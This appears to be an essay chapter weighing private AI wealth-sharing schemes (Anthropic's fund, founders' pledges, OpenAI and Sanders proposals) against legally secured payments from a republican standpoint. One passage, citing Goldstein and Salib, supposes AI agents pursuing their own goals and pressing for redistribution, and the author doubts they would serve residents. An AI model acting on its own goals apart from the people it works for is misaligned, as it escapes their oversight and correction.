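AI companies have begun to promise the public a share of their wealth. *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the leading companies sketched such plans as they prepared to sell shares on the stock market, and that the companies call sharing imperative because AI may disrupt people's work and livelihoods. None of the plans would guarantee everyone anything like $60,000 a year. But they raise the same question as the company example, because someone other than the recipients can end most of them.

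### Anthropic's fund and its founders' pledges

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, announced a Public Benefit Fund on October 18, 2026. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company would commit 5% of its shares to the fund if stockholders approve. Its board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to charities or "direct distributions to specific populations", and Anthropic mentions workers whose jobs AI makes less stable as one group it could help.

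Eight days later, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic had put 846.8 million shares into the fund. At the $83 a share that investors paid in the public offering, which closed on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026), those shares are worth about $70 billion. That is a lot for a charitable fund but not for a national income, since dividing it among some 340 million Americans would give each a single payment of a little over $200.

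The fund could grow quickly if Anthropic does. If the company's value rose by 50% from the baseline, the original 5% would be worth 1.5 times as much. If the board also added the 2%, the fund would be worth 2.1 times its baseline value. But the board does not have to add anything, so more than a quarter of the larger fund would depend on its decision.

The board also has a good deal of freedom over the first 5%. Anthropic set up the fund as a limited liability company that it wholly owns, and says it chose this over a registered charity so that it could adjust between forms of giving. A registered charity must keep its assets for charitable purposes, and public officials can enforce that, whereas the owner of an ordinary company can usually change the company's purpose. However, Anthropic says that none of the fund's Anthropic shares will pay for lobbying or political donations. Three days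 after the announcement, it had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would receive support, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

Some of this flexibility is useful, because nobody knows which workers AI will hurt most, and a fund that had to name its recipients in 2026 would probably name some of the wrong ones. But Anthropic could keep its freedom to choose recipients and still bind itself to an amount, for example by signing a contract with an independent trustee to pay out 5% of the fund's value every year.

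A displaced worker who hoped for money from the fund would currently have no enforceable claim to it. She could keep any payment she received, but she would have no right to the next one. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. But under Delaware law, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce that duty, not the people it is supposed to benefit.

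Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg. At $83 a share, 80% of that is about $16 billion each, or $112 billion together, much more than the fund holds. Anthropic also matches shares that its employees pledge, and about half of employees take part. The company says the fund, the founders' pledges and the employee scheme together make up roughly 20% of its shares.

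Breaking a pledge would damage a founder's reputation, which is a real deterrent for people as well known as these. But if a pledge names no recipient, no clinic or displaced worker can sue to enforce it. The money becomes secure only when a founder transfers it, and then only for the charity that receives it, which may have complete discretion over whom it helps.

Anthropic's smaller programmes work similarly. Under Claude Corps, the company pays fellows to work at nonprofits and gives each of at least 400 host organisations a $10,000 grant and free use of Claude (Fortune, 2026). Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, hopes the company will learn from the first round and run the programme again. A host that has signed an agreement can presumably enforce its grant, but it has no power to make Anthropic hold a second round.

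### Giving away shares and keeping the votes

A share normally gives its owner a claim on the company's value and a vote on how the company is run. Anthropic has largely separated the two. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes several classes of shares. The public can buy Class A shares, which have one vote each. Class N shares have the same economic value but almost never carry a vote, and most of their holders are business partners such as Amazon and Google. The shares in the Public Benefit Fund are Class N.

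There is also a single Class F share, which belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. It has no economic value but carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. Investors paid about $93.5 billion for 1.127 billion Class A shares in the offering, but the founders could outvote them with that one share even if they all voted the same way.

So a founder who gives away 80% of his shares becomes much less rich but keeps all his power. Lichtenberg notes that the founders would keep their say over the controlling vote even if they gave away 98%. The founders did not have this power before. In August, Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned only about 2% of the company.

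In the discussion of luck egalitarianism, we imagined an owner who could not keep more than $60,000 for herself but still decided who else got paid. The founders' pledges have a similar effect, though each founder would still have about $4 billion. An 80% pledge should impress someone who worries mainly about the founders' wealth, but not someone who worries about their power, which the pledge doesn't affect.

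The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, and the founders use their share to elect the rest. The trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders largely run the company indefinitely, and says that they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

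Discretion over the fund therefore lies with the directors, and indirectly with seven founders and, at the time of the filing, four trustees (the fifth seat was empty). Kolodny, who thinks people can be subordinate only to other natural persons, could point to these individuals. The rules about who decides are public and fairly detailed, which Lovett would count in Anthropic's favour. But the published terms hardly limit what these people may decide about the fund, and the recipients do not help choose any of them.

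This concentration of votes may make the fund safer in one respect, because ordinary investors who might want the $70 billion back cannot outvote founders who want to keep the fund going. But the recipients also depend on the founders who protect them from the investors, just as the residents depended on the despot who ordered the courts to enforce their payments.

### Shares for children and funds that need a law

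Elon Musk had complete discretion over whether to make his reported gift of SpaceX shares to American children, but if they own the shares outright, he cannot take them back. A child whose shares went missing could go to court. She would still depend on whoever runs SpaceX for the shares' value, and a child born next year would have no claim unless somebody made another gift. In the company example, this would be like the owner giving each resident a one-millionth share of the machines instead of a cheque.

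Musk has also talked about a "universal high income". Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, list him among those who have endorsed a universal basic income, and suggest that "universal high income" might be a better name if the economy were growing explosively. Musk can recommend such a policy to the government but cannot enact it, and his recommendation gives nobody a claim to the income.

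OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed a public wealth fund in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026). It calls the paper's policy ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and invites others to refine them or choose among them "through the democratic process". By June it had received more than 400 responses. OpenAI also offers research grants of up to $100,000 for work on such ideas, which it can award as it likes.

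Forst should prefer OpenAI's approach to Anthropic's in one way, because OpenAI says that citizens should settle the terms. But Anthropic has set aside shares, while OpenAI's proposal gives the public nothing until legislators act. If legislators created a fund, they would decide who got paid, and residents could enforce only the claims the statute gave them.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that on June 1, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a US sovereign wealth fund that would give the public a 50% stake in AI companies. Because the law would require the stake, a company could not withdraw it after a bad year or a change of leadership, but Congress could repeal the law, sell the shares or spend the returns on something else. Alaskans learned that a formula in a statute does not by itself entitle anyone to the money.

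A 50% stake would not necessarily bring control either. Anthropic's Class A shares together can never have more than 49.9% of the vote, so a public fund that owned half of them would have less than 25%. If Sanders wants the public to have a say in how AI companies are run, the law would need to change voting rights as well as ownership.

### The same payment with different control

Trammell and Ho, researchers at Epoch AI, compare proposals for sharing income after artificial general intelligence, by which they mean technology, including robotics, that could take many people's jobs. They argue that the proposals differ mainly in how much control they give people over capital, meaning the machines and companies that produce the income. The table follows their ordering, from least control to most, and each arrangement is assumed to pay every resident the same $45,000 a year.

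| Arrangement | What a resident controls | What could end the payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Philanthropy | Nothing | The givers change their minds |
| Universal basic income | A vote for the government that taxes and regulates the companies | The legislature repeals it, or the companies move out of reach |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A vote for the government, which is also a shareholder | The legislature changes the fund's rules, or returns are poor |
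| Individually owned capital | Her own shares, perhaps with votes | She sells them, returns are poor, or the state takes them |
| Individually owned capital with "kill switches" | Her own machines, which she can direct, shut down or destroy | The machines fail, or someone disables her control |

The residents' bank statements would look the same under all five arrangements, but for a republican the first is much worse than the others.

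Trammell and Ho admit that the kill switches might sound cartoonish and would be very dangerous if implemented badly, but they include them to show how far the principle could go. The switches would let people stop production as workers do in a strike, which may matter when there is no labour left to withdraw.

The ordering is not exact. Trammell and Ho point out that a democratic government voting as one large shareholder might give citizens more influence than they would have as millions of separate small shareholders. They add that the shares may or may not carry votes. If every resident owned Class N shares in Anthropic, they would have property that nobody could take back at will, but no influence over the company.

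Musk's gift also shows that a benefit can move from one end of the table to near the other. It is philanthropy when he decides to make it and individually owned capital once the children have the shares. So the objection to philanthropy applies mainly to gifts that people need again every year. A rich owner could free people from her power with a single gift, as long as she gave them enough and gave up control of it.

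Trammell and Ho offer three possible reasons for the state to give people capital rather than cash they could use to buy shares. People may save too little or invest badly. Large investors may be able to buy and manage assets more cheaply than individuals can. And concentrated ownership may harm everyone, since the wealthiest could use what they own to gain undue political influence. The third reason is the most important to republicans. A resident who sells her shares to pay for a holiday gives up some of her security, but if most residents do the same, whoever buys the shares gains power over every resident, including those who kept their shares. Restrictions on sale would prevent this, and so would a sovereign fund, because no individual can sell her part of it.

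### Whether transfers can outlast work

Republicans have reason to worry about AI companies even before any company stops a payment. While companies need workers, workers can bargain, strike or change employers. If machines replace them, they will need these payments more and have less to bargain with. Trammell and Ho describe the worry that the state might then stop paying a basic income to people whose work was no longer worth much. On this argument, democracy and the welfare state spread after the Industrial Revolution partly because factories needed educated workers, who could organise.

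Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic. Essentially every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour is not considered very valuable, including the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly. They see nothing that must bring these transfers to an end. If one rich person cheats on his taxes today, the others' taxes fund the courts that make him pay. Each of them keeps paying because he would be punished too if he stopped.

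Pensions are good evidence that transfers can last, but they have advantages that payments to displaced workers may lack. Most people expect to grow old, and many pensioners feel they have already paid for what they receive. American families on cash welfare had neither advantage, and they lost their entitlement to it.

The same logic could in principle sustain philanthropy. Owners of machines might keep cooperating with one another only if each made a yearly gift to non-owners. But a single shock could end this arrangement, as could a new bargain among the owners, to which the recipients would not be a party. Trammell and Ho write that, to their knowledge, "no one proposes relying on it".

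Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, are more confident about existing institutions. They argue that markets under democratic government are the best way to manage even a far future full of advanced AI. One of their arguments, about how the rich can commit themselves to redistribution, comes from a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which the poor can revolt.

Suppose a country produces 100 units of income a year, of which the poor get 20. A revolt would permanently destroy a fifth of the country's output, and the poor might lose, but on average they would end up with 40 a year. The rich offer them 45 not to revolt. Both sides would gain if this lasted, since the rich would keep 55 instead of an average of 40. But a revolt is possible only about one year in five, and everyone knows the rich will go back to paying 20 in the other four. The offer is therefore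 worth an average of only 25 a year, so the poor revolt.

If the rich give everyone the vote, they can make a promise of redistribution that the poor will believe. The voter in the middle, who is not rich, then decides how much to redistribute, and she will still want the $45,000 after the danger has passed. The rich cannot easily take the vote back, because they would need broad consent or a coup. This is close to the republican case for the $45,000 law.

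Goldstein and Salib acknowledge a weakness in the argument. If the state could use AI to make revolt hopeless, the rich would have no reason to share power. They reply that new technology might also give ordinary people powerful weapons, so that leaders had more to fear, and that AI agents might have their own goals and press for redistribution. Neither reply is very comforting. Citizens' ability to build terrible weapons would be a worse problem than an insecure basic income, and AI agents pursuing their own goals might not bargain on the residents' behalf.

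Their argument is stronger for countries that are already democracies, because there the owners would have to take the vote away rather than refuse to grant it. The loss of the American welfare entitlement is a weak counterexample. Congress ended it while the families who received it could vote, but they were a small minority, so the median voter was not one of them. If AI replaced most workers, the median voter would depend on such support.

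Voters could still be afraid to use their power. In the company example, everyone knew the company could stop all payments the day after an election. Even a company that could not do that might move abroad to avoid a tax. Trammell and Ho note that shareholders, whether individuals or a sovereign fund, receive their dividends wherever the company goes. Public ownership would therefore make the democratic promise easier to keep, at least if foreign governments respected that ownership.

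Goldstein and Salib are wary of ownership schemes like these. Discussing proposals to share the resources of space among everyone, they argue that collective ownership weakens the incentive to use resources well, while dividing them into tiny parcels makes it expensive to assemble enough to be useful. The second objection has little force against shares in AI companies. If a million people each own a square metre of a field, any one of them can block a farm, but a million people can own shares in a factory without each having to approve what it makes. The first objection is more relevant to a government that owns half of every AI company and also regulates them, because it might protect its dividends when it should enforce its safety rules.

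They also point out that early owners do not always stay dominant. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Competition helped erode those leads, and the government broke up Standard Oil, but more than forty years after Rockefeller founded it. People who had lost their wages could not wait that long for an income.

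So there is a good case for sharing ownership early, even if we expect democracy to survive. It requires only that a law would be easier to pass while AI companies still need workers, investors and public goodwill than after they stop needing them. Trammell and Ho similarly urge people to use the options that technology opens up before fewer of them are politically feasible. Goldstein and Salib could accept this too, since early legislation would use democracy in just the way they recommend. Legislators who act early will know less about which jobs will disappear and how much AI companies will be worth, but they don't need to know either to set up a fund that owns shares. The fund would have a lot to distribute if the companies did well and little if they did badly, but in that case fewer people would probably have lost their jobs to AI.

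### Two offers compared

Suppose that AI has put a million people out of work. Anthropic's fund could pay each of them $10,000 a year at the board's discretion, or a public fund that owns half the shares in AI companies could pay them the same amount under a statute that lets them sue for it. Neither arrangement exists, but Anthropic says it might explore direct distribution of the first kind, and Sanders's proposal could take the second form. The payments would cost $10 billion a year, so the private fund would last about seven years if its shares held their value, and the recipients' income would be insecure even if Anthropic never wanted to stop paying.

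Pettit would prefer the public fund, provided citizens really controlled the government that ran it. How strongly he objected to Anthropic's payments would depend on whether people could do without them. Lovett would also prefer the fund, because published rules would govern its payments. If officials could waive those rules for people they liked, he would see much less difference between the fund and Anthropic's payments.

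Rawls would see Anthropic's payments as gifts that were made within an unjust structure and did not change who owned the machines. The public fund would be a step towards the liberal socialism he was willing to accept, but he would ask how a 50% stake affected investment. If it slowed the companies so much that the poorest ended up worse off, he would want a smaller stake, as long as the owners' remaining wealth did not let them dominate politics.

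On the Kantian argument, the state should not leave people who have lost their livelihoods relying on Anthropic's goodwill. Forst would object to the first offer because Anthropic's board had set it alone, whereas elected legislators would have debated the second.

Luck egalitarians might prefer Anthropic's fund, because it could help people anywhere. An American public fund would probably pay only Americans, so a translator in Manila who lost her job to the same AI system as American translators would get nothing, although she did not choose where she was born. Forst's theory has a version of this problem too, since the translator could not vote for the legislators who excluded her. But Anthropic would also have to choose to pay her, and if it chose some other population, she would have no more recourse against the company than against Congress.

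Anderson and Kolodny would both prefer the statute. Anderson would value it because recipients could criticise an AI company without risking $10,000 a year. Kolodny would be glad that recipients were no longer subordinate to a few founders and trustees, but he would object if the founders kept their 50.1%, because they would then have far more influence than anyone else over a technology that everybody used.

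Carter and Kramer would ask which payments were more likely to continue. A $70 billion fund with committed founders might outlast a statute that passed by one vote and faced repeal after the next election. If so, they would say that Anthropic's offer left people freer, at least until the money ran out.

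## How to weigh fair shares against secured freedom

Republicans, Kantians and relational egalitarians would all prefer an enforceable $60,000 a year to a discretionary $60,000, and few luck egalitarians would object. The company example is harder because the enforceable payment is $15,000 smaller than the discretionary one. A republican will say that justice requires the law anyway. A luck egalitarian may say that the company's shares are perfectly just but still vote for the law for some other reason. If both vote for the law, they may disagree only about how to use the word "just".

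### What depends on the word "justice"

The first step in the test for verbal disputes that Moen takes from Chalmers is to ask what difference the choice of terms makes. If it makes none, the dispute is merely verbal. We can therefore ask both sides to state their views without the word "justice". The luck egalitarian might say that no resident has less than another through bad luck, but that it would be good to secure the payments. The republican might say that the residents may demand security, that the state should provide it before pursuing other goals, and that no amount of money from the company makes up for lacking it. The luck egalitarian could accept or reject any of the republican's claims, so any real disagreement between the two is about those claims.

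The two sides probably differ little on whether residents may demand security. If residents may demand it, a legislature that votes the bill down wrongs them rather than merely disappointing them. Pluralists can accept this, because they already think citizens may demand things other than fair shares, such as safe buildings.

Priority makes a larger difference. Rawls called justice the first virtue of social institutions, and thought people should reform or abolish unjust laws however efficient they were. Anyone who agrees with him and counts insecurity as an injustice has to deal with insecurity first. Suppose the legislature has time this year either to pass the payment law or to fix a tax muddle that costs every resident $3,000. The republican has to choose the payment law, even if the company is very unlikely to stop paying before next year's session, while a pluralist could fix the taxes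 first.

The two sides disagree most about whether generosity can make up for insecurity. A tenant on a noisy street may have no complaint if the rent is low enough. But if her landlord has been opening her letters, a lower rent doesn't make up for that unless she agreed to it, even if she is better off than she would be elsewhere. Republicans think that living at the company's discretion is like having a landlord who may open one's letters. Someone who judges only shares can treat it like the noise. Both know exactly what the company can do, and they would still disagree if they used the same vocabulary.

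Chalmers calls a concept "bedrock" if nobody can explain it in more basic terms, and Moen reports that he suggests some moral theorists may regard "ought" as bedrock. The dispute may come down to that concept, with two people agreeing on every fact about the company but still disagreeing about whether the residents ought to take the extra $15,000. They should at least work out first what the extra money is worth given the risk that comes with it.

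### Thirty years of payments

Suppose the first payment is certain and that before each later one there is a fixed chance, *q*, that the company stops for good. A resident has no other income after that, and we count a dollar in thirty years as worth the same as a dollar today. The chance that she receives her *n*th payment is then (1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1), and the expected number of payments over thirty years is the sum of these chances, (1 − (1 − *q*)^30) / *q*. If *q* is 1%, she can expect 26.0 payments of $60,000, and if it is 2%, 22.7. Under the law, she receives $45,000 thirty times, or $1.35 million.

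| Yearly chance that the company stops for good | Average total from the company | Chance of all 30 payments | Chance of getting less than the law would pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $1.56 million | 75% | 20% |
| 2% | $1.36 million | 56% | 36% |
| 5% | $0.94 million | 23% | 68% |

The two arrangements break even near 2.1%, where the average is 22.5 payments. (If the first payment were at risk too, the company's totals would be slightly lower, and the law would already be ahead at 2%.)

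Nobody could tell from the company's record whether its yearly chance of missing a payment is above or below 2.1%. If the chance were 5%, the law would be a much better choice, but the company would still have a 63% chance of making all of its first ten payments.

Most people would also want to avoid the risk itself. An extra $15,000 does less good to someone who already has $45,000 than the first $15,000 did. If, for illustration, the value of a year's income rises with its square root, a resident needs four times as much money to be twice as well off. If she spends each payment in the year she gets it, $60,000 is worth only 15% more to her than $45,000, although it is 33% more money. The break-even chance then falls to about 1%. The calculation still understates the danger if a year without income means hunger, because it values such a year at zero when the value should be negative.

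A careful resident could live on $45,000 a year and save the rest. She would need at least 23 payments to live on that amount for thirty years, and if the chance of withdrawal were 2% each year, she would have a 36% chance of getting fewer. The residents could not insure one another, because the payments would stop for all of them at once.

The law could also be repealed. If there were a 1% chance each year of permanent repeal, the company would be the better choice financially as long as its own yearly chance of stopping stayed below about 3.2%. So residents who care only about money should compare the two risks.

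On a republican view, all these sums are incomplete because they include only losses that occur after the payments stop. A resident who gets all thirty payments has still lived for thirty years at the company's discretion, as people do under a kindly master.

The sums also treat the chance of withdrawal as fixed, but the residents' own behaviour may affect it. Suppose the chance is 1% if they keep quiet and 3% if they criticise the company. Speaking freely would then reduce a resident's average total from $1.56 million to $1.20 million. If everyone keeps quiet, relying on the company looks very safe, but the $1.56 million leaves out the criticism they gave up to keep the risk low. Carter and Kramer could count this as a loss of overall freedom too.

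### What people will pay to stay in control

Economists have tried to measure whether people value control apart from what it gets them. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) report that a large majority of their subjects did. In their experiment, one person, the principal, could choose between two projects or delegate the choice to another person, the agent. Whoever chose also decided how much effort to pay for, and more effort made the project more likely to succeed. The principal stated the lowest effort by the agent at which she would delegate. At that level of effort, keeping control and giving it up should have been equally attractive to her.

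Later, the principals priced pairs of lotteries, with no decision left to keep or delegate. One lottery in each pair had the same payoffs and odds as keeping control, and the other had those of delegating at the stated minimum. If a principal put a higher price on the delegation lottery, she had been giving up the difference to keep control.

Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) give an example in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. A principal who keeps control has a 60% chance of 144 points and otherwise gets 64, an average of 112. She will delegate only if the agent's effort is at least 40, which would give her a 40% chance of 140 points and 100 otherwise, an average of 116. If she cared only about averages, she would accept an effort of 30, so she is giving up 4 points, or about 3.6%, to keep control.

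The real principals gave up much more, 16.7% on average. When Buffat and colleagues repeated the experiment with 60 principals in Cologne, using the original instructions and software, the average was 17.0%. They also let 30 two-person teams act as principals, and these gave up 17.6% on average. The 21 teams in which both members were content with how they had decided things gave up only 8.6%. The other nine, in which at least one member had felt excluded or had given up trying, gave up 38.7%, though nine teams are too few to support a strong conclusion.

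It is less clear what people are paying for. A principal who keeps control decides the agent's earnings as well as her own, so she may enjoy power over the agent or dislike depending on the agent's choice. To separate these motives, Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014), in *Decision Rights*, had people bid for the right to make a choice that affected two players. They varied how much the winner's preferences would determine her own outcome (freedom) or the other player's (power), and how much the other player's preferences would determine the winner's outcome (interference). On average, bidders valued the right itself at about 20% of the gap between the best and worst payoffs. A dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of 56 to 77% of them, depending on the analysis.

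That result fits the republican view, but other experiments fit it less well. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) found that people in France and Japan valued control because they wanted to rely on themselves, and found no significant desire for independence from others or for power. *The Role of Non-Interference in Preferences for Autonomy in Pay* (Pikulina and Tergiman, 2020) found that most people would not pay to reduce others' interference in their pay when they gained nothing else by it, though those who would gave up a meaningful part of their pay. The motive matters in the company example because a secure cheque protects a resident from interference but may do little for someone who wants her income to depend on her own efforts.

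A newer method gives a smaller average. In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp identified pairs of lotteries between which each of 1,422 people was indifferent, so that nobody gained anything by choosing. They then asked what each person would pay to choose instead of letting someone else choose. People paid 5.0% of the lotteries' expected value on average, but only 53.8% paid to choose, while 19.1% would pay nothing either way and 27.1% paid to have somebody else choose. The average halved when a coin toss replaced the other person, so much of the payment seems to have been to avoid another person's decision.

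Outside the laboratory, Mas and Pallais varied the terms they offered to applicants for real call-centre jobs in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements* (2017). The average applicant would give up 20% of her wages to avoid a schedule that the employer set at short notice. A vendor's summary, Soon's *What Will Workers Give Up to Avoid an Employer-Set Schedule?* (2026), reports that applicants gave up just as much to avoid irregular hours that the employer had fixed and disclosed before the job began, so they may have minded the hours more than the employer's power to change them.

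These percentages have different bases, so we cannot combine them. The law would cost a resident 25% of the company's payment. The nine discontented teams gave up more than that, but the overall averages are all lower. Even the lower figures can matter when added to the risk of losing the money. If a resident needed 17% more from the company to consider its payment as good as one by right, the break-even chance of withdrawal would fall from 2.1% to about 0.9%. Nobody has shown that the 17% applies to the residents. They would be giving up control of their livelihoods for life, while the participants in Cologne were playing for about €25 over a couple of hours.

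### Why preferences do not decide what is just

Many voters would probably sell their vote in the next election for $50. We do not conclude that the right to vote is worth $50, or that a party may buy votes. The sale would harm other voters, and a poor voter would accept less than a rich one, although their votes count equally.

The same objections apply to pricing the residents' security by what they would pay for it. A resident who would willingly leave everything to the company cannot decide for her neighbour, and the legislature cannot repeal the law for only one of them. Freundt and Herz, in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, found that preferences for autonomy were widespread in nine countries but differed starkly between them. If preferences determined what was just, the same company paying the same $60,000 could be acting justly in one country and unjustly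 in another.

Preferences still matter when a democracy has to decide what to do. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare menus of hospitals available to two other people. When one menu offered more freedom but the best hospital on the other was at least as good, participants judged the freer menu better overall in 48% of cases, and more than 80% of participants did so at least once. Results were very similar across countries. The researchers distinguish how people rank such menus from how we ought to rank them, but argue that the first can inform the second, for example by showing which policies voters would support. A legislator could use such findings to estimate how much income voters would give up for the payment law, though she would still need a rule for deciding how much they should have to give up.

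### Four rules for choosing

One possible rule is that residents should never trade security for money. Rawls gives the basic liberties this kind of priority over income, and a republican could extend it to a secure livelihood. The best reason for the rule is that the AI holder may be enormously rich, and so able to pay whatever price residents put on their security, especially as the machines improve. Residents who sold their security would also lose the means of getting a better deal later, so a single bad bargain could be permanent.

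But strict priority is hard to accept when people must give up a lot of money to secure a little. Suppose the company offered every resident another $40,000 a year if the legislature made $450 of the $45,000 discretionary. Taken literally, the rule requires the residents to refuse, even though $450 is too little to make anyone grovel.

The rule would also be too harsh in a very poor country, so Rawls gives liberty priority only in reasonably favourable conditions. Where people are too poor to use their liberties effectively, he lets a society accept less liberty if that is necessary to reach the point where everyone can enjoy them equally. If the law could guarantee only $500 a year, and many people were too hungry or too badly schooled to take part in politics, they could accept the company's terms. But the arrangement would have to help bring about equal liberty, for instance by paying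 for schools and courts that the company did not control. Keeping people fed and quiet for fifty years would not be enough. This exception does not cover the company in our example, because people with $45,000 a year can already use their liberties effectively.

A threshold handles the $450 better. Residents first secure enough income to deal with anyone as an equal, and above that level they ask only whether the shares are fair. Pettit's eyeball test could set the threshold, and Rawls or a luck egalitarian could supply the standard of fairness above it. If the threshold were $25,000, the law could guarantee that much and leave the company to pay the other $35,000 at its discretion. Everyone would still get $60,000, and the company could not silence anyone by cutting off the money they need for food.

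People plan their lives around the income they actually receive. After ten years on $60,000, a resident may have a mortgage and a child at university. A company that can take away 58% of her income can frighten her even if she could still afford food without it. So the threshold cannot be a fixed sum. The more the company pays at its discretion, the more security its recipients need, and a very generous company could push people below the threshold by raising its payments. A sensible version of this rule would limit the discretionary part or require several years' notice of any cut.

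Pluralists prefer to weigh the values case by case. They might choose $45,000 held by right over $60,000 granted at the company's discretion, but take the company's $60,000 over $20,000 held by right, without claiming to know the exact amount at which their preference would switch. People make most hard decisions this way. Republicans could accept this approach too, since Pettit allows that domination reduces freedom by degrees.

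Weighing each case separately goes wrong when the cases come one after another. Each year, the residents could ask whether to pass the law now or wait until next year. If they could still pass it after the company stopped, they would be risking only one year's income, and waiting would leave them better off on average as long as the chance of a stop that year was below 25%. That is about twelve times the break-even chance for a permanent withdrawal. So they would have good reason to wait, and the same reason the year after. Meanwhile, the company could be buying newspapers and financing parties, and after twenty years of decisions that each seemed reasonable at the time, the residents might no longer be able to pass the law.

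The residents could instead take the money while campaigning for the law. The $60,000 would help pay for the campaign, and they can accept it without approving of the terms. Refusing it would not make the company less powerful. Rawls thought people have a duty to help bring about just institutions, at least when they can do so, in words Moen quotes, "without too much cost to ourselves". In a society that already protects people, Pettit asks citizens only to be ready to speak out when they notice something wrong, but people who do not yet have that protection will have to do more.

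This approach is hardest to follow when the company punishes people for campaigning. Suppose a campaign lasts five years and is certain to succeed, but raises the yearly chance of permanent withdrawal from 1% to 3% until the law passes. If the law secures $45,000, a resident's average total over thirty years is about $1.28 million, compared with $1.56 million if everyone keeps quiet. If it secures the full $60,000, the average is $1.61 million, which is more than residents would get by keeping quiet. They therefore have a financial reason to demand a right to what they already get instead of settling for less. But a real campaign might fail, and if the company credibly threatened to withdraw as soon as one began, many people would reasonably decide that the risk was too great.

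In the company example, the residents should ideally aim for a threshold of security that rises with their dependence. Until they reach it, they do best to take the money while pressing for the law. Above it, they can weigh money against security as they like. But strict priority is right that they should not sell their votes, free press or right to organise at any price, because without these they could neither press for the law nor defend it.

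### When refusing would leave people destitute

The residents in our example have $45,000 to fall back on, but many of the people who depended on USAID had nothing. Once we include Rawls's allowance, none of the four rules implies that people should refuse the company's $60,000 if the alternative is hunger.

Republicans have their own reason for saying so. Someone who turns down the money on principle gives up her income without becoming free, because she will soon need food from a neighbour, an employer or a charity, and any of them could be a worse master than the company.

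Her acceptance does not show that the terms are just, though, because she would have accepted almost anything. The worse her alternative, the clearer it is that she should take the money, and the more power the company has over her once she does.

Even without a law, a giver in this position can promise not to punish critics and can put some of the money beyond its own control. For example, the company could pay each resident $55,000 a year for five years and give the remaining $5,000 a year to an independent trustee. The trustee would then hold $25,000 for each resident, enough to live on for a year if the payments stopped. That would not satisfy Pettit, but the residents would have a year to find other work, leave or organise. A company that pays out $60 billion a year can afford such a fund. If a small charity that depends on its own donors cannot, the complaint is against the governments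 that left people relying on it.

Someone with a secured payment can still end up destitute if she borrows against it. Trammell and Ho suggest that a government might restrict borrowing against a future basic income, as it already does with social security. This would take an option away from residents who want a large sum now. But republicans have good reason to support the restriction, because a resident who pledged thirty years of payments to a bank would exchange the company's power over her for the bank's.
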